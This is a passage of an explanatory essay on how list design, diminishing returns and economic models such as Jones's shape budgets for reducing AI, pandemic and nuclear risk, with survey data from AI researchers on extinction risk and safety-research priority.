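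Fox and Clemen found that listing possibilities on separate lines affected people's probability estimates more than reminding them of those possibilities did. They asked about the chance that a school other than Wharton would next top a ranking of business schools. Naming Chicago, Harvard and other obvious candidates in the question did not raise the estimate, but giving each school its own line did.

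It is less certain why people drift toward equal shares when they divide a budget. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb suggest that people may see spreading money as safe, or may fall back on an equal split because it is easy to defend when a sum can be divided in countless ways.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a probability judgment as a weighted mix of the person's real support for an event and an equal prior. The same model can describe a budget:

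share given = (1 − *w*) × unbiased share + *w* × equal share

The weight *w* is 0 for someone who ignores the list and 1 for someone who splits the budget equally among its items. If two similar groups see different lists, dividing the difference in their answers by the difference in the equal share gives an estimate of *w*. The table applies this to the experiments above.

| Item | Equal share on the two lists | Answer on the two lists | Estimated *w* |
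|---|---|---|---|
| International fund's share of a donation | 20% and 50% | 21% and 55% | 1.1 |
| Probability that the Jakarta index ends at 4,000 or below | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% | 1.0 |
| Health-care division's share of capital | 17% and 33% | 20% and 33% | 0.8 |
| Share of aid for families earning up to $75,000 | 17% and 83% | 48% and 96% | 0.7 |
| Probability that the NASDAQ ends at 4,000 or below | 25% and 75% | 25% and 50% | 0.5 |
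| Probability that the society exceeds 1,000 members | 20% and 80% | 12% and 27% | 0.25 |

These weights are only approximate. In the student-aid experiment, a fixed weight of 0.7 would imply an unbiased share of well over 100% for the poorer families, which is impossible. Participants probably also favoured whichever bracket was lowest on their list, and the formula has no term for that.

### How two opposite views of AI come to look alike

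Suppose that, without bias, Nadia would give AI 80% of a budget and Paul would give it 20%. The list has five risks, so an equal share is 20%. If each person's answer falls halfway between their unbiased answer and the equal share, as the students' NASDAQ answers imply, Nadia gives AI 50% and Paul still gives it 20%, because his unbiased answer already matched the equal share. The gap between them falls from 60 percentage points to 30, although neither has changed their mind.

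Suppose the foundation replaces "AI" with separate entries for misuse, accidents and loss of control. The list now has seven items, so AI's combined share under an equal split rises to three-sevenths, or 43%.

| | AI as one item of five | AI as three items of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia (unbiased share 80%) | 50% | 61% |
| Paul (unbiased share 20%) | 20% | 31% |
| Gap in percentage points | 30 | 30 |
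| Ratio | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Splitting AI into three items raises both totals by 11 points but leaves the gap at 30 points, because the equal share adds the same amount to both answers. How far the gap shrinks in percentage points depends only on the weight given to the equal split. The ratio between the answers also depends on the list. It falls from its unbiased value of 4 to 2.5 when AI is a single item, and to about 2 when AI is split into three.

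The new list can also change the ranking. If Paul divides the other 80% evenly, all his risks tie at 20% on the list of five. On the list of seven, AI's three entries add up to 31%, while every other risk gets about 17%. Nadia and Paul would then appear to agree that AI deserves the most money, but only because the foundation changed its form.

The same mixture could account for Daniel's budget of $30 million for AI, $38 million for pandemics and $32 million for nuclear war. Dividing $100 million in proportion to his probabilities would give AI 17%, pandemics 56% and nuclear war 28%. Giving that division a weight of 0.2 and an equal split a weight of 0.8 reproduces his budget to the nearest million. But a belief that good pandemic projects would soon run out could produce similar numbers, so one budget isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

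### Whether expertise or strong views protect people

The participants in these studies were mostly students and members of the public, and people who work on catastrophic risk might rely less on equal shares. Fox, Ratner and Lieb found some support for this. When they grouped wines by grape or by region, the grouping had less effect on people who had bought more wine in the past year. But Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of their experiments with 607 Americans and found no sign that expertise reduced the effect (p = 0.84).

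Li did confirm partition dependence itself, but found smaller effects. In the student-aid experiment, the difference between the groups fell from 3.5 to 2.1 times the typical spread of individual answers, which is still very large. In another experiment, it fell from 1.3 to 0.4 times that spread.

Xing and colleagues tested whether people with strong views are less affected by the choice of list. They repeated the student-aid experiment at Wesleyan University, where the end of need-blind admissions had led to protests. Many of the 121 participants received aid themselves. On average, participants still gave families earning up to $75,000 95% of the money with one list of income brackets and 49% with the other. The researchers then showed both lists to 98 more people, who used the last digit of their student number to find out which one to fill in. This group could see that the brackets were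 arbitrary, but the averages were still 93% and 52%. Aid recipients gave slightly more to poorer families than other participants did, but Xing and colleagues found no evidence that the choice of list affected them less.

Those results also weaken the theory that people treat the list as a hint from the researcher about what matters. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb cite experiments with real stakes, in which people divided money among lotteries that some of them later played, and the grouping still changed their choices.

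Professionals are affected too, though members of the Decision Analysis Society were affected only mildly. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) cites a study in which researchers grouped job applicants by a trait, and experienced human-resources staff then picked a set that varied more on that trait. Knowledge seems to reduce the effect more when people estimate probabilities, as the NASDAQ answers suggest, than when they divide money. An AI expert dividing a budget also has to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which they may know no more about than other participants do.

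Clarifying people's preferences beforehand may reduce the drift toward equal shares more than general expertise does. When MBA students rated snacks before choosing some, the grouping of the snacks influenced their choices less. Tournament participants had spent months forecasting the risks before the closing survey, so they may have relied less on equal shares then than at the start.

The effect doesn't always appear. Fox, Ratner and Lieb had reported that people spread their choices across bowls of candy, but Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, found no clear effect in three experiments with 300 people. Ding and Feldman repeated four earlier studies of probability wording with 603 Americans and found mostly weaker effects. In the one study where people chose between options instead of stating a probability, they found no consistent effect.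 These failures involved candy and bets, but the experiments on dividing a sum of money have held up well.

### Testing whether agreement about a budget is real

The most direct test would be to randomly give half of each camp a list with "AI" as one item and the other half a list with AI as three items. If the total for AI stays the same, the list isn't producing the agreement. If it rises, researchers can estimate *w* from the change, then divide the gap between the camps by (1 − *w*) to estimate the unbiased gap. For Nadia and Paul, 30 ÷ 0.5 gives the original gap of 60 points. Researchers should estimate *w* separately for each camp, because a camp that knows less about the risks may lean more on equal shares. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb also suggest having the same person answer under several groupings and reconcile any differences.

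An easier check, which works on completed surveys, is to compare the answers with an equal split. If many respondents give exactly 20% to each of five risks, similar averages are weak evidence of similar beliefs. Even if nobody does, the equal split may still have influenced their answers. Nadia's 50% looks like a considered judgment, but the equal split pulled it down by 30 points.

Pairwise trade-offs avoid the list altogether. A researcher could ask, "Would you rather fund $1 million of AI safety research or $3 million of pandemic prevention?" and change the second figure until the person has no preference. If Nadia's figure is $10 million and Paul's is $500,000, they disagree strongly about where money does the most good, even if their budgets look similar. Asking people to choose among finished budgets may also help. Benartzi and Thaler's participants put 56% of their savings into stocks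 when they divided the money themselves, but 75% when they chose among ready-made mixtures of the same two funds.

Letting people give ranges instead of single numbers is less promising. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the categories still affected people who gave a lower and an upper probability, even though they could have given a wide range to show that they didn't know.

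Researchers should also check whether each person's budget follows their own risk estimates, but a correlation alone can miss a bias toward equal shares. If everyone averages their unbiased share with an equal share, the budgets still correlate perfectly with the unbiased shares, because the relative spacing of the answers doesn't change. The slope is halved, though, so a person whose unbiased share for AI is 10 points higher than someone else's gives it only 5 points more. A shallow slope can also mean that people think AI risk is hard to reduce, so it is more convincing as evidence of bias when changing the categories also changes the answers.

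The overlap between camps is harder to distort. A uniform pull towards equal shares shrinks the differences within each camp by the same proportion as the differences between camps. Budgets that were easy to match to a camp will therefore stay easy to match, unless random variation in the answers hides the smaller gap between camps.

### When spreading the money is prudent

People can have good reasons to spread money. Returns diminish as the best projects on any risk run out. Uncertainty can also favor equal shares. Small errors in expected returns can greatly change which investment portfolio looks best, so an even split can be more reliable when nobody can estimate those returns well. Estimates of catastrophic risk are at least as unreliable. Huberman and Jiang (2006), in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, found that many savers divide their contributions evenly among the funds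 they have picked, which may be only a few of those on offer. They note that this could be rational, unlike dividing money evenly among whatever funds a plan happens to include.

Regrouping the options can help show whether an even split reflects prudence or bias. Suppose an investor splits her savings evenly between a stock fund and a bond fund, and her employer then adds a second, nearly identical stock fund. She will keep about half her money in bonds if she was being prudent, but only a third if she was dividing it evenly among the listed funds. A prudent funder should likewise give AI the same total whether it is listed as one item or three. Misuse, accidents and loss of control may each offer separate projects worth funding, but those projects exist whether or not the list names them. Researchers can also show everyone both lists in advance, so that neither group gets extra information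 from the list it is given.

Another way to separate these explanations is to change the size of the sum. A funder with $50 billion could easily fully fund the best AI projects, and would then have good reason to move on to other risks. An additional $10,000, as in one of the tournament's questions, is far too small for that. Someone who wanted it to reduce as much risk as possible would give nearly all of it to the option they thought best, even if they were unsure of their estimates. If people divide $10,000 as evenly as $50 billion, diminishing returns can't be the reason. They might be treating the $10,000 as a vote on how donors in general should behave, but the researchers could rule that out by telling them that nobody else will follow their choice.

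## From a risk estimate to a spending figure

Like equal shares, diminishing returns can bring two people's budgets together. They are a good reason for people who disagree about a risk to spend similar amounts on it. How similar the amounts are depends on how quickly the returns fall.

### How quickly returns fall

Suppose a funder has already spent *x* on a risk of probability *p*, and the next dollar brings a benefit of

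p × x^(−η)

The parameter η (eta) describes how quickly returns diminish. Each time spending doubles, the benefit of another dollar falls by 29% if η is 0.5, by half if η is 1, and by three-quarters if η is 2.

To do the most good with a fixed sum, the funder should move money towards whichever risk offers the larger benefit for the next dollar, until that benefit is the same everywhere. If we call this common benefit λ, then for every risk

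p × x^(−η) = λ, so x = (p ÷ λ)^(1/η)

Since λ is the same for every risk, the best spending on each is proportional to p^(1/η). The table shows how much more money a risk should get if it is ten times as likely as another. It also shows the results for Ruth, who puts the risk from AI at 3%, and Daniel, who puts it at 0.3%. Both put pandemics at 1% and nuclear war at 0.5%.

| η | Spending on a risk ten times as likely | Ruth's share for AI | Daniel's share for AI |
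|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times as much | 88% | 7% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 67% | 17% |
| 2 | 3.2 times as much | 50% | 24% |

Dividing money in proportion to risk is therefore right only when η is 1. Budgets should differ more than the probabilities do if returns diminish more slowly than that, and less if they diminish faster.

But diminishing returns can't easily explain the budgets Ruth and Daniel chose. Ruth thinks an AI catastrophe is six times as likely as a nuclear one, yet gives AI $36 million and nuclear war $30 million. If money works equally well against both, η would have to be almost 10. Doubling the spending on a risk would then make the next dollar about 900 times less useful.

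The formula accounts for tractability by multiplying p by *t*, the fraction of a risk that a dollar removes, which can differ between risks. The best spending on each risk is then proportional to (p × t)^(1/η). Ruth's estimate of the AI risk is ten times Daniel's, but he expects each dollar of research to remove ten times as large a share of it as she does. If they agree about the other risks, they should spend the same on AI whatever η is.

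*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* discusses how far differences in tractability can offset differences in size. In its example, Amy thinks one cause is 300 times larger than another, and Bernard replies that the larger one may be 100 times less tractable. If returns are logarithmic (η = 1), the larger cause should then get three times as much money. The post argues that Bernard's claim is very strong, because it would require the smaller cause to be unusually tractable, returns to be far from logarithmic, or nobody to have a feasible plan for the larger cause. The tenfold difference between Ruth and Daniel is much easier to believe.

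The same formula applies when people are asked how large the total budget should be, except that λ now depends on what else the money could buy. Ruth and Helen disagree tenfold about every risk. If they agree about the value of other uses of money, their total budgets should differ by a factor of 100, 10 or 3.2, depending on η.

### Jones's model of optimal spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked a budget-size question about AI. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a typical person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk of extinction, and consumes the rest, *c*. The person chooses *x* to maximize

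u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction at the end of the period, *V* is the value of life after that, and β discounts the future. Spending more on safety means consuming less now in return for a better chance of being alive later. At the best level of spending, the two effects of one more dollar balance:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

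The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the reduction in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of future life. Jones rearranges this so that *s*, the share of income spent on safety, depends on three factors:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. Jones uses a risk of 1% over the next two decades and values life at the roughly $10 million per expected death averted that American agencies use in cost-benefit analysis. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and it is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so by this estimate it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

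To get more precise answers, Jones assumes that each additional dollar removes a constant fraction of whatever removable risk is left:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

The table explains the parameters. Jones doesn't set α directly, but derives it from the third and fifth rows.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
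| Share of that risk that unlimited money could remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable part that one year's entire GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |
| How quickly extra consumption loses its value (θ) | 2 | Fixed |
| Weight on next year relative to this year | 0.99 | Fixed |
| Weight on future generations | None | Fixed |

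In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones also reduces the value of life to allow for ageing. A 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years will have only 30 left when the risk arrives in ten years. The relevant value is therefore $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting.

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Remaining risk |
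|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

Changing the other parameters one at a time gives shares between 5.9%, when money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5%, when people also value a future generation as large as the present population. The best share rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. It is 7.2% if a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, 15.8% if it would remove 50%, and 12.5% if it would remove 80%. The share falls at the end because very effective spending soon leaves little risk to remove. Two people who agree on the size of the risk could therefore choose similar budgets because one thinks safety work is not very effective and the other thinks it is so effective that little money is needed.

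Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain parameter at random from its range. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations. When risks of up to 10% were allowed, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the best amount was zero in 12.8% of the simulations.

### A small gap on one side of the threshold, a total one across it

In Jones's results, risks of 0.5% and 2% differ by a factor of four, but the best shares to spend, 8.3% and 23.2%, differ by a factor of 2.8. The disagreement shrinks because each further dollar removes less risk than the last and takes away more satisfaction, since the person has less left to consume.

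At low risks, the model does the opposite. It is best to spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more than it brings, which happens when

α × φ × δ₀ × value of future life < 1

In the baseline, α is 6.9 and the risk is 1%, so the left side is 6.9 × 0.5 × 1% × 122, or 4.2. For a risk of 0.1% it is 0.42, so the best amount to spend is zero. Jones uses a rougher approximation, which gives 3 and 0.3. Spending becomes worthwhile above a risk of about 0.24%.

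Just above the threshold, spending rises much faster than risk. Solving Jones's equation for a risk of 0.25% gives optimal spending of only 0.6% of GDP. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should then spend 25 times as much as someone who puts it at 0.25%, though their estimate is only four times as high. Spending differs by a smaller factor than the risk estimates only when both estimates are well above the threshold.

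The best share of GDP to spend was zero in 33.1% of Jones's simulations and at least 1% in 65.1%. Under these assumptions, a share above zero but below 1% was best in fewer than 2% of simulations. A person who is unsure which side of the threshold the world is on might still choose modest spending as a compromise, but Jones's calculation doesn't test that choice because it finds the best share for each simulated world separately.

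If Ruth's and Helen's figures for AI referred to the next decade, Ruth would spend 27% of GDP and Helen 2.7% under the baseline equation. Their spending would differ by almost exactly the same factor of ten as their risk estimates, a disagreement that a fixed budget hides.

### Counting the cost in every year

These shares are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, using Jones's figure of $85,000 for annual GDP per person. This spending reduces the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, or about a quarter of what they would pay.

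The model counts all ten years of spending in the period when it calculates how much the risk falls, but sets the benefit against only one year of lost consumption. Counting the lost consumption in all ten years divides the left side of the zero-spending condition by ten. In the baseline, it falls from 4.2 to 0.42, so optimal spending becomes zero. The risk above which any spending is worthwhile rises from 0.24% to 2.4%.

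Spending could still be worthwhile if it works better than the baseline assumes. At a risk of 1%, spending a full year's GDP would have to remove more than about 81% of the removable risk. If it removed 99%, the top of Jones's range, the best spending level would be about 2% of GDP a year. The same correction reduces the quick estimate from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, which is still about $56 billion a year for the United States.

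In slides from August 2025, Jones repeated the higher shares but also concluded, more modestly, that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones gave a minimum of 1% of GDP and said that nobody needs to believe the probability is 90% before wanting to act. That last point still holds after the correction, but the case for acting on a 1% risk now depends much more on what the money can achieve.

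### The tournament's forecasts on either side of the line

In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2050 was 0.03% among superforecasters and 1.1% among AI experts. We can apply Jones's condition to these figures if we assume that the risk arrives after 20 years and that the forecasts describe what would happen if nobody spent anything on safety. Both assumptions simplify, since 2050 was 28 years away and the forecasters presumably expected some safety work. The other parameters keep their baseline values. The longer period raises α to 13.9 and lowers the value of future life to about 74 years of consumption.

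A result above 1 in the table means that some spending is worthwhile.

| Version of the condition | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| As Jones calculates it | 0.15 | 5.6 |
| Counting lost consumption in all 20 years | 0.008 | 0.28 |
| The same, if a year's GDP removes 99% of the removable risk | 0.05 | 1.9 |

By Jones's calculation, the superforecasters should spend nothing and the experts should spend about 11% of GDP a year. With the full cost counted, both groups should spend nothing if safety work is moderately effective, but their spending figures differ again if it is very effective. The experts' risk estimate is 37 times the superforecasters' in every case. Whether that gap changes what they should spend depends on how high the risk must be for spending to be worthwhile. That threshold depends on how effective safety work is, which the tournament's forecasts don't measure.

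The result also depends on which events are counted. A selfish person has reason to count catastrophes short of extinction, because they could die in one. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.73% chance of killing over 10% of people by 2050. If AI catastrophes short of extinction killed a quarter of people on average, a typical person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would be about 0.2% rather than 0.03%. The superforecasters' figure in the first row would then rise from 0.15 to about 1, which is the threshold.

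### What a small reduction is worth

Another approach starts with a particular programme and asks whether its benefits exceed its cost. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley did this for a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including research on AI safety. Jones cites their work as showing that the case for large spending doesn't depend on giving weight to future generations. Their calculation goes as follows:

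1. The measures cost less than $400 billion over a decade.
2. They reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
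5. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still more than the cost.

None of these steps uses the total risk, so people who disagree about it could accept the whole calculation. But their estimate of the total affects how plausible they find the second step. Shulman and Thornley's sources imply a total risk of about 1.85% per decade, so the measures would need to remove about a twentieth of it. Someone who puts the total at 0.185% would have to believe the same measures remove more than half of it.

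The calculation also covers three risks at once. Pandemic measures could provide most of the benefit while the AI measures cost more than they are worth, so someone sceptical about AI risk could support the package and still want to drop its AI component. The result depends on which country pays, since the same reduction in risk would be worth only about $26 billion to a country with a fifth of America's population and a fifth of its value per life.

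Rose Hadshar's informal post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the tournament's forecasts. Hadshar had not checked the calculations. If each catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people, the superforecasters' 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 implies an average of about 7.1 million deaths worldwide, about 0.3 million of them American. At $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate, lowering the catastrophe risk by 1%, from 0.73% to about 0.723%, is worth $8.4 billion to the United States. Lowering the superforecasters' extinction risk by the same proportion is worth $3.4 billion.

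These figures are probably too low, because the catastrophes could kill far more than 10% of people and because Hadshar discounts every death as if it happened in 2050. Spread over 28 years, $8.4 billion is about $300 million a year. A 1% cut in the risk of a nuclear catastrophe is worth $21 billion, so superforecasters who cared about catastrophes by 2050 should pay more for it than for an equal percentage cut in AI risk.

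The method preserves the disagreement between the groups, because the value of a cut is proportional to the risk. The experts' estimate of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 makes the same 1% cut worth about $57 billion. But both groups would approve a programme that achieved it for $2 billion, and only the experts would approve one that cost $20 billion. Their disagreement affects decisions only about programmes that cost between $8 billion and $57 billion for each 1% cut in the risk.

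### Why both results can hold

Superforecasters should value a cut in AI risk at billions of dollars, yet in Jones's model they should spend nothing on it, because the cut costs more than it is worth to them. Hadshar calculates only the value of a 1% cut, and concludes that governments should spend heavily if sufficiently cheap ways to achieve it exist. Jones's baseline assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which is itself half of the total. Removing the first 1% of the total risk would then cost about 2.9% of a year's GDP, or roughly $900 billion for the United States. That is far more than the $8.4 billion the cut is worth, but if a laboratory could achieve the same cut for $1 billion, it would be worth funding.

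The dispute is therefore about the first few billion dollars, where Jones's assumption is least natural. His formula calculates what the first dollar achieves from a guess about what a whole year's GDP would achieve, which people find hard to imagine. The first projects might be much more productive than the average project if $31 trillion were spent.

The threshold exists because the formula gives the first dollar a limited benefit. Any rule with that property produces a threshold, including one in which every dollar removes the same amount of risk. The rule at the start of this section has no threshold, because x^(−η) grows without limit as spending approaches zero. Under that rule, the first dollar is worth spending however small the risk, so people whose risk estimates differ tenfold will all spend something, though in different amounts.

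Suppose every doubling of total spending until 2050 removes another 1% of the original risk of an AI catastrophe, which is the case where η is 1. On Hadshar's valuation, the superforecasters should then spend about $12 billion in total and the experts about $83 billion. The experts' total is about seven times the superforecasters', the same ratio as between their forecasts, and nobody chooses to spend nothing.

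That rule can't be exactly right either, because a risk can't keep falling by the same amount forever and the first dollar can't be infinitely useful. A more realistic curve would be steep at first and limited at both ends. It would have a threshold, but one so low that it rarely matters for a field with no funding. The threshold can matter again when the question is about additional money. If donors have already paid for the cheap projects, someone with a low estimate may reasonably want to keep the existing budget and add nothing, while someone with a high estimate wants to multiply it.

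### Nobody knows what safety research buys

The results of these calculations depend heavily on effectiveness, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026) builds an economic model around this uncertainty in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, an AI developer is 18 months from building AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe while delaying the developer by no more than 12 months. Without protection, the final system's monthly risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times.

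Meeting the cap would take at least 17 of the 30 months available, even if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety and safety research were as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, no plan can meet both the cap and the deadline. Two people who agree on the danger could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the policy is possible, even if their estimates of research productivity differ by less than a factor of two. The assumed productivity is based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on data.

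Better evidence about productivity could change a budget as much as better evidence about risk. A trial measuring how much a safety method reduces dangerous behaviour in current AI systems would help, although a funder would still have to guess whether the method will work on more capable ones.

### Whether the value of a life still applies

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay they want for a slightly more dangerous job. If people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, that value is $10 million. Multiplying it by a 1% risk gives $100,000, but the same people might be unable to pay that much, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP. Jones's model partly allows for this, because giving up consumption becomes more painful as people get poorer.

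Extinction also differs from many separate deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that families and populations can recover from individual deaths by having children, but not from extinction. People may therefore reasonably accept a risk to their own lives that they would reject for humanity. If so, a spending figure based on the usual value of a life is too low.

The same paper calculates what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk from AI entirely. With a 3% discount rate and AI that makes the economy grow by 30% a year, they would give up 25% to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later. If both chances were 10%, they would give up 94%. A tenfold gap in risk becomes less than a fourfold gap in willingness to pay, because nobody can give up more than 100% of their consumption. This calculation has no threshold,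 since it assumes the payment removes the risk.

These figures depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is the parameter θ in Jones's model. Jones also calculates the largest risk of immediate extinction worth accepting in exchange for the same rapid growth. That risk is 45% if θ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. Economists have used θ mainly to study saving and ordinary financial risks, and Jones warns that its application to extinction is unexplored. Two people with identical forecasts but different values of θ could therefore disagree far more about what to do than the superforecasters and experts disagreed about the risk.

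### Safety money that speeds up AI

In Jones's model, spending on safety can only reduce the risk, but research that makes AI systems more reliable can also make them more capable and bring dangerous systems closer. The effect of safety spending also depends on where the resources come from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares a developer taking computing power for safety from customers, which leaves the pace of AI development unchanged, with taking it from research on more capable systems, which slows development down.

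In this model, as with a fixed budget, the overall level of risk largely cancels out, so disagreement about it makes little difference to the choice. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best policy Gan tested that also slows research. The condition that decides which source is cheaper is also the same in both cases.

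Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the developer's safety share before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. Such side effects could even reverse the usual link between fear and spending, so that the person more worried about AI has the smaller safety budget. If a project makes AI safer but also speeds its arrival, Ruth may refuse to fund it because she thinks the extra speed is too dangerous, while Daniel funds it because he expects faster AI to do mostly good.

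## Surveys of AI researchers and safety leaders that ask for more or less

Few surveys ask experts how much money should go to reducing AI risk. More often they ask whether something, such as safety research, should get more attention than it does now. Two groups have answered both this kind of question and questions about the chance of catastrophe. Most of the AI researchers in one large survey wanted society to do more. A few dozen leaders in AI safety, who give much higher estimates of the danger, were split over whether to do more or less about AI systems that escape human control.

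### What AI researchers think the chance of extinction is

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered them $50 each to take a survey, and 2,778 (15%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presented the full results in a journal two years later.

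Respondents imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also answered one of three questions about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The means in the table come from a preprint of the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

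| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| Humans can't control AI, and this causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |

The event in the last row is one way for the event in the second row to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet respondents gave it a higher median and a higher mean, as they had in 2022, and the 2023 difference between the means is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Answers varied much more between respondents than between wordings. For the event in the second row, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

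According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 were variations on one theme, the 5% median. Critics have also suggested that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

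Another worry is that people who write "5%" mean something far smaller. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. But it acknowledges that the survey doesn't distinguish extinction from disempowerment, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the estimates.

### Seven in ten wanted more safety research

The survey also asked whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now. On a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more", 70% of the 1,329 respondents who saw the question chose "more" or "much more". The other 30% did not, although Pillay (2024) reported in TIME that the researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise this research.

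The survey defined safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at minimising risks. Its examples included research on long-term existential risks, methods for making AI systems easier to interpret, and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. Half the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias, which made no detectable difference to their answers. Under this definition, researchers could ask for more safety research because they worried about extinction, biased hiring software or unreliable code. In another part of the survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

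Earlier rounds suggest that the priority answers don't closely follow the risk estimates. The share who wanted more safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both times. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10% over the same period. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the share who wanted more safety research rose slightly, to 70%. That rise could be due to chance, since only 263 people answered the priority question in 2022.

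A better test would compare individuals' answers, but Grace and colleagues don't break down the priority answers by risk estimate. Their totals still show that at least half of the respondents who put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 10% wanted more safety research. Only 38% of respondents put it at 10% or higher. Even if all of them were among the 70% who wanted more, the other 32% must have come from the 62% who gave lower estimates.

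The same reasoning is less informative about people with very low estimates. About 42% of respondents put the probability below 5%, and the survey totals would be possible even if only 29% of that group had asked for more. Many people on both sides of the 10% line must therefore agree on priorities, but agreement may be much weaker among those below 5%. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could check this.

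AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In October 2025 the group still described them as "coming soon". AI has advanced so far since 2023 that the older answers may no longer reflect the field's views.

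### When a priority question reveals a disagreement

A person's answer to a priority question depends on how much they want done and how much they think is already being done. Suppose Ruth thinks the world should spend $500 million a year on AI safety research, and Daniel thinks $150 million. The table shows how they would answer at three levels of current spending.

| Current spending | Ruth | Daniel |
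|---|---|---|
| $100 million | More | More |
| $300 million | More | Less |
| $600 million | Less | Less |

They disagree by $350 million in every row, but their answers differ only when current spending lies between the amounts they want. If nearly all AI researchers thought that society was neglecting safety research in 2023, most would have asked for more, however much they disagreed about the amount. Letting people choose between "more" and "much more" helps a little, but two people who want the same amount may choose different answers.

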